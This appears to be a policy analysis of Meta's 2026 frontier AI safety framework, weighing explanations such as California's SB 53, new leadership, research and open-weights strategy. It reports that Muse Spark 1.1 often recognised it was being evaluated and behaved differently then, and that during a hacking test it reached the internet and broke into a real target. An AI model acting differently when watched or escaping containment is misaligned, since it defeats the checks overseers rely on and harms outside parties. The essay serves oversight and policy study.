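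The clearest influence on the text is the law. Meta now counts as "frontier" any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. It promises to send the authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, to protect staff who report violations, and to publish a justification when it changes the framework. Each promise corresponds to a duty in SB 53, and none was in the 2025 text. The two outcomes Meta chose, failures of evaluation and of monitoring, also fit the Act's concern with models that evade oversight.

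Even so, the law doesn't fully explain Meta's framework, because a company writing only for the Attorney General could have written less. Meta described scenarios it had no settled way to test, such as staff losing the skill to supervise AI. It also promised to publish a specification of how its models should behave, including that they accept being shut down.

Changes in Meta's language on openness support the open-weights explanation. In 2025, Meta wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem", and it called publishing weights "full release". The 2026 text does not repeat that intention. It lists "open release" as one of five kinds of deployment, alongside a new category for models that Meta releases widely in its products without publishing the weights. Meta added loss of control to the framework in the same revision.

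The evidence had also improved. Both published limits use tests that did not exist in February 2025, so Meta could not have written that part of the section then. Researchers had also begun to treat loss of control as a practical planning problem. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, covers how to respond to such incidents. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) analyses the degrees and dynamics of loss of control for policymakers. Meta could reasonably say that a subject too vague to measure in 2025 had become partly measurable by 2026. It set thresholds only where its threat models were mature, which fits that account.

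The new framework makes the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk responsible for assigning risk ratings and deciding on deployment. Before that, an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. The change gives a safety specialist a formal say, although the director reports to the chief AI officer, who is also responsible for catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic. The director when the framework came out was Summer Yue, who later signed the July 2026 letter.

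LeCun's departure may explain little of the change in Meta's framework. He was Meta's most famous sceptic, but other managers ran the teams that built Llama, and there is no public evidence that he wrote or shaped the 2025 framework. The arrival of new leaders is a more plausible explanation.

The effects of several of these changes cannot be separated. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* says Meta lost its leading place in open models following the reception of Llama 4. Zuckerberg then rebuilt the company's AI division in 2025, which led to both the new staff and the closed model. Any effect of hiring people from closed laboratories would therefore appear at the same time as any effect of closing the model. The effects of the law and the research are also hard to separate, because lawmakers drew on the researchers' warnings, and Stix and colleagues cite SB 53 as a reason for the growing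 attention to the subject.

A revision in August 2025 would have helped separate the possible explanations, because the new leaders had arrived by then and California had not yet passed its law. Meta's change log lists no revision between the two versions, so the new leadership left the old text in place for roughly nine months. This slightly favours the law, or the approaching launch of a more capable model, over new staff acting alone. The evidence is weak because new leaders with no new flagship to release may have more pressing work than rewriting the policy.

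### Muse Spark 1.1 and the August incident

Meta opened Muse Spark to outside developers in July, letting them build agents on it. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July and still based on the April framework, the new version took harmful actions in 1.1% of runs on the Agentic Misalignment test, down from 47.7%. Its honesty score on MASK rose from 89.1% to 95.7%.

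The improvement may be real, but the model remarked in about 79% of the Agentic Misalignment runs that it might be under evaluation, and it behaved measurably differently in those runs. Meta reported that harmful actions were rare even then, but a published limit is much less useful once models recognise the test behind it. The model also passed seven of eleven tasks that measure awareness of its own environment, up from four, and Meta could no longer rule out a "high" rating for cybersecurity before safeguards. Meta left its loss-of-control rating at "moderate or lower".

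Less than a month later, on 5 August, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during a hacking evaluation and broken into a real target. Two days later, Blunt Rochester (2026), a Democratic senator from Delaware, wrote to Zuckerberg to ask about Meta's containment, monitoring and decision to reduce safety guardrails during tests. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* attributes the internet access to a misconfigured test environment in an evaluation run with Irregular, a security company.

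Like the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July, this one happened during a test of hacking ability. It also exposed a weakness in Meta's April framework, which set thresholds for failures of evaluation and monitoring but left failures to contain a model for further research. The model got outside through a mistake in the test setup and then its own hacking, without needing the ability to fool its evaluators or disable a monitor.

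The disclosure reveals little about Meta's motives, because every explanation predicts disclosure under the conditions Meta faced. Both rivals had already made their own disclosures, so silence would have looked bad if the story had come out later. California's incident-reporting rules also gave Meta a reason to be open.

Meta's doubts had rested on the lack of real cases, and now it had a case of its own. Yet ABC News reported that six weeks later Zuckerberg was still arguing that each laboratory could handle safety on its own. He may have thought that a configuration error called for better configuration, which is a reasonable reading of one incident.

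### Muse Glimmer and the return to open weights

On 10 August, five days after the disclosure, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, meaning that Meta trained it to imitate the larger model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) says it is designed for agents that run on a user's own machine and has a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

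Meta had commercial reasons for the reversal. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* cited the rising cost of running AI and demand from businesses for more control over their models. Futurum thought Meta had concluded that distribution mattered more than control. Zuckerberg framed the reversal as a contest with China, writing in an essay quoted in Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) that American open models should be the best in the world and that obstacles to them should be removed.

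Meta returned to open release, but most of its other circumstances stayed the same. SB 53 still applied, the new leaders were still there, and the research had not gone away. If Meta had added loss of control in April only because its best model was closed, it would likely have been tempted to drop or play down the risk. But the preparedness section of its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, still lists loss of control beside chemical, biological and cyber risks.

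Meta's decision to keep loss of control on the small model's card counts moderately against the open-weights explanation. If, to use invented figures, Meta had a 95% chance of keeping the risk on the card when the law, the staff or the evidence had driven the April change, and a 50% chance when the closed release had driven it, the likelihood ratio would be 1.9. That would lower a 50% credence in the open-weights explanation to about 34%. The second figure may be too low, because the risk was easy to keep. A small model is likely to fall well short of the framework's initial tests, so naming loss of control on its card didn't jeopardize a release. Removing a risk that Meta had named four months earlier would also have attracted attention.

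Muse Glimmer also shows how the framework handles a model that Meta cannot monitor after release. An initial test of whether a model could evade a monitor is still useful, because a model too weak to evade one is probably also safe without one. But Meta's safeguards for models that could evade a monitor rely on monitoring.

Meta's decision on whether to release the weights of a flagship model such as Muse Spark 1.2 would therefore be a much better test of how much its commercial attachment to open weights influences its safety policy. The model's predecessor had already reached "high" for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and those safeguards depend on Meta hosting the model. The influence would look weak if Meta applied its open-release rules strictly and held back a model it had promised to publish, and strong if it loosened the rules to allow the release.

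The next revision of the framework will be another test. Meta committed to updating the text at least every twelve months, so a new version is due by April 2027. The 2026 text allows Meta to remove outcomes as well as add them. After the August incident, a company that followed the evidence would probably move containment from its list of research topics to its list of thresholds, but neither the rules Meta already has to meet nor its return to open weights gives it much reason to do so.
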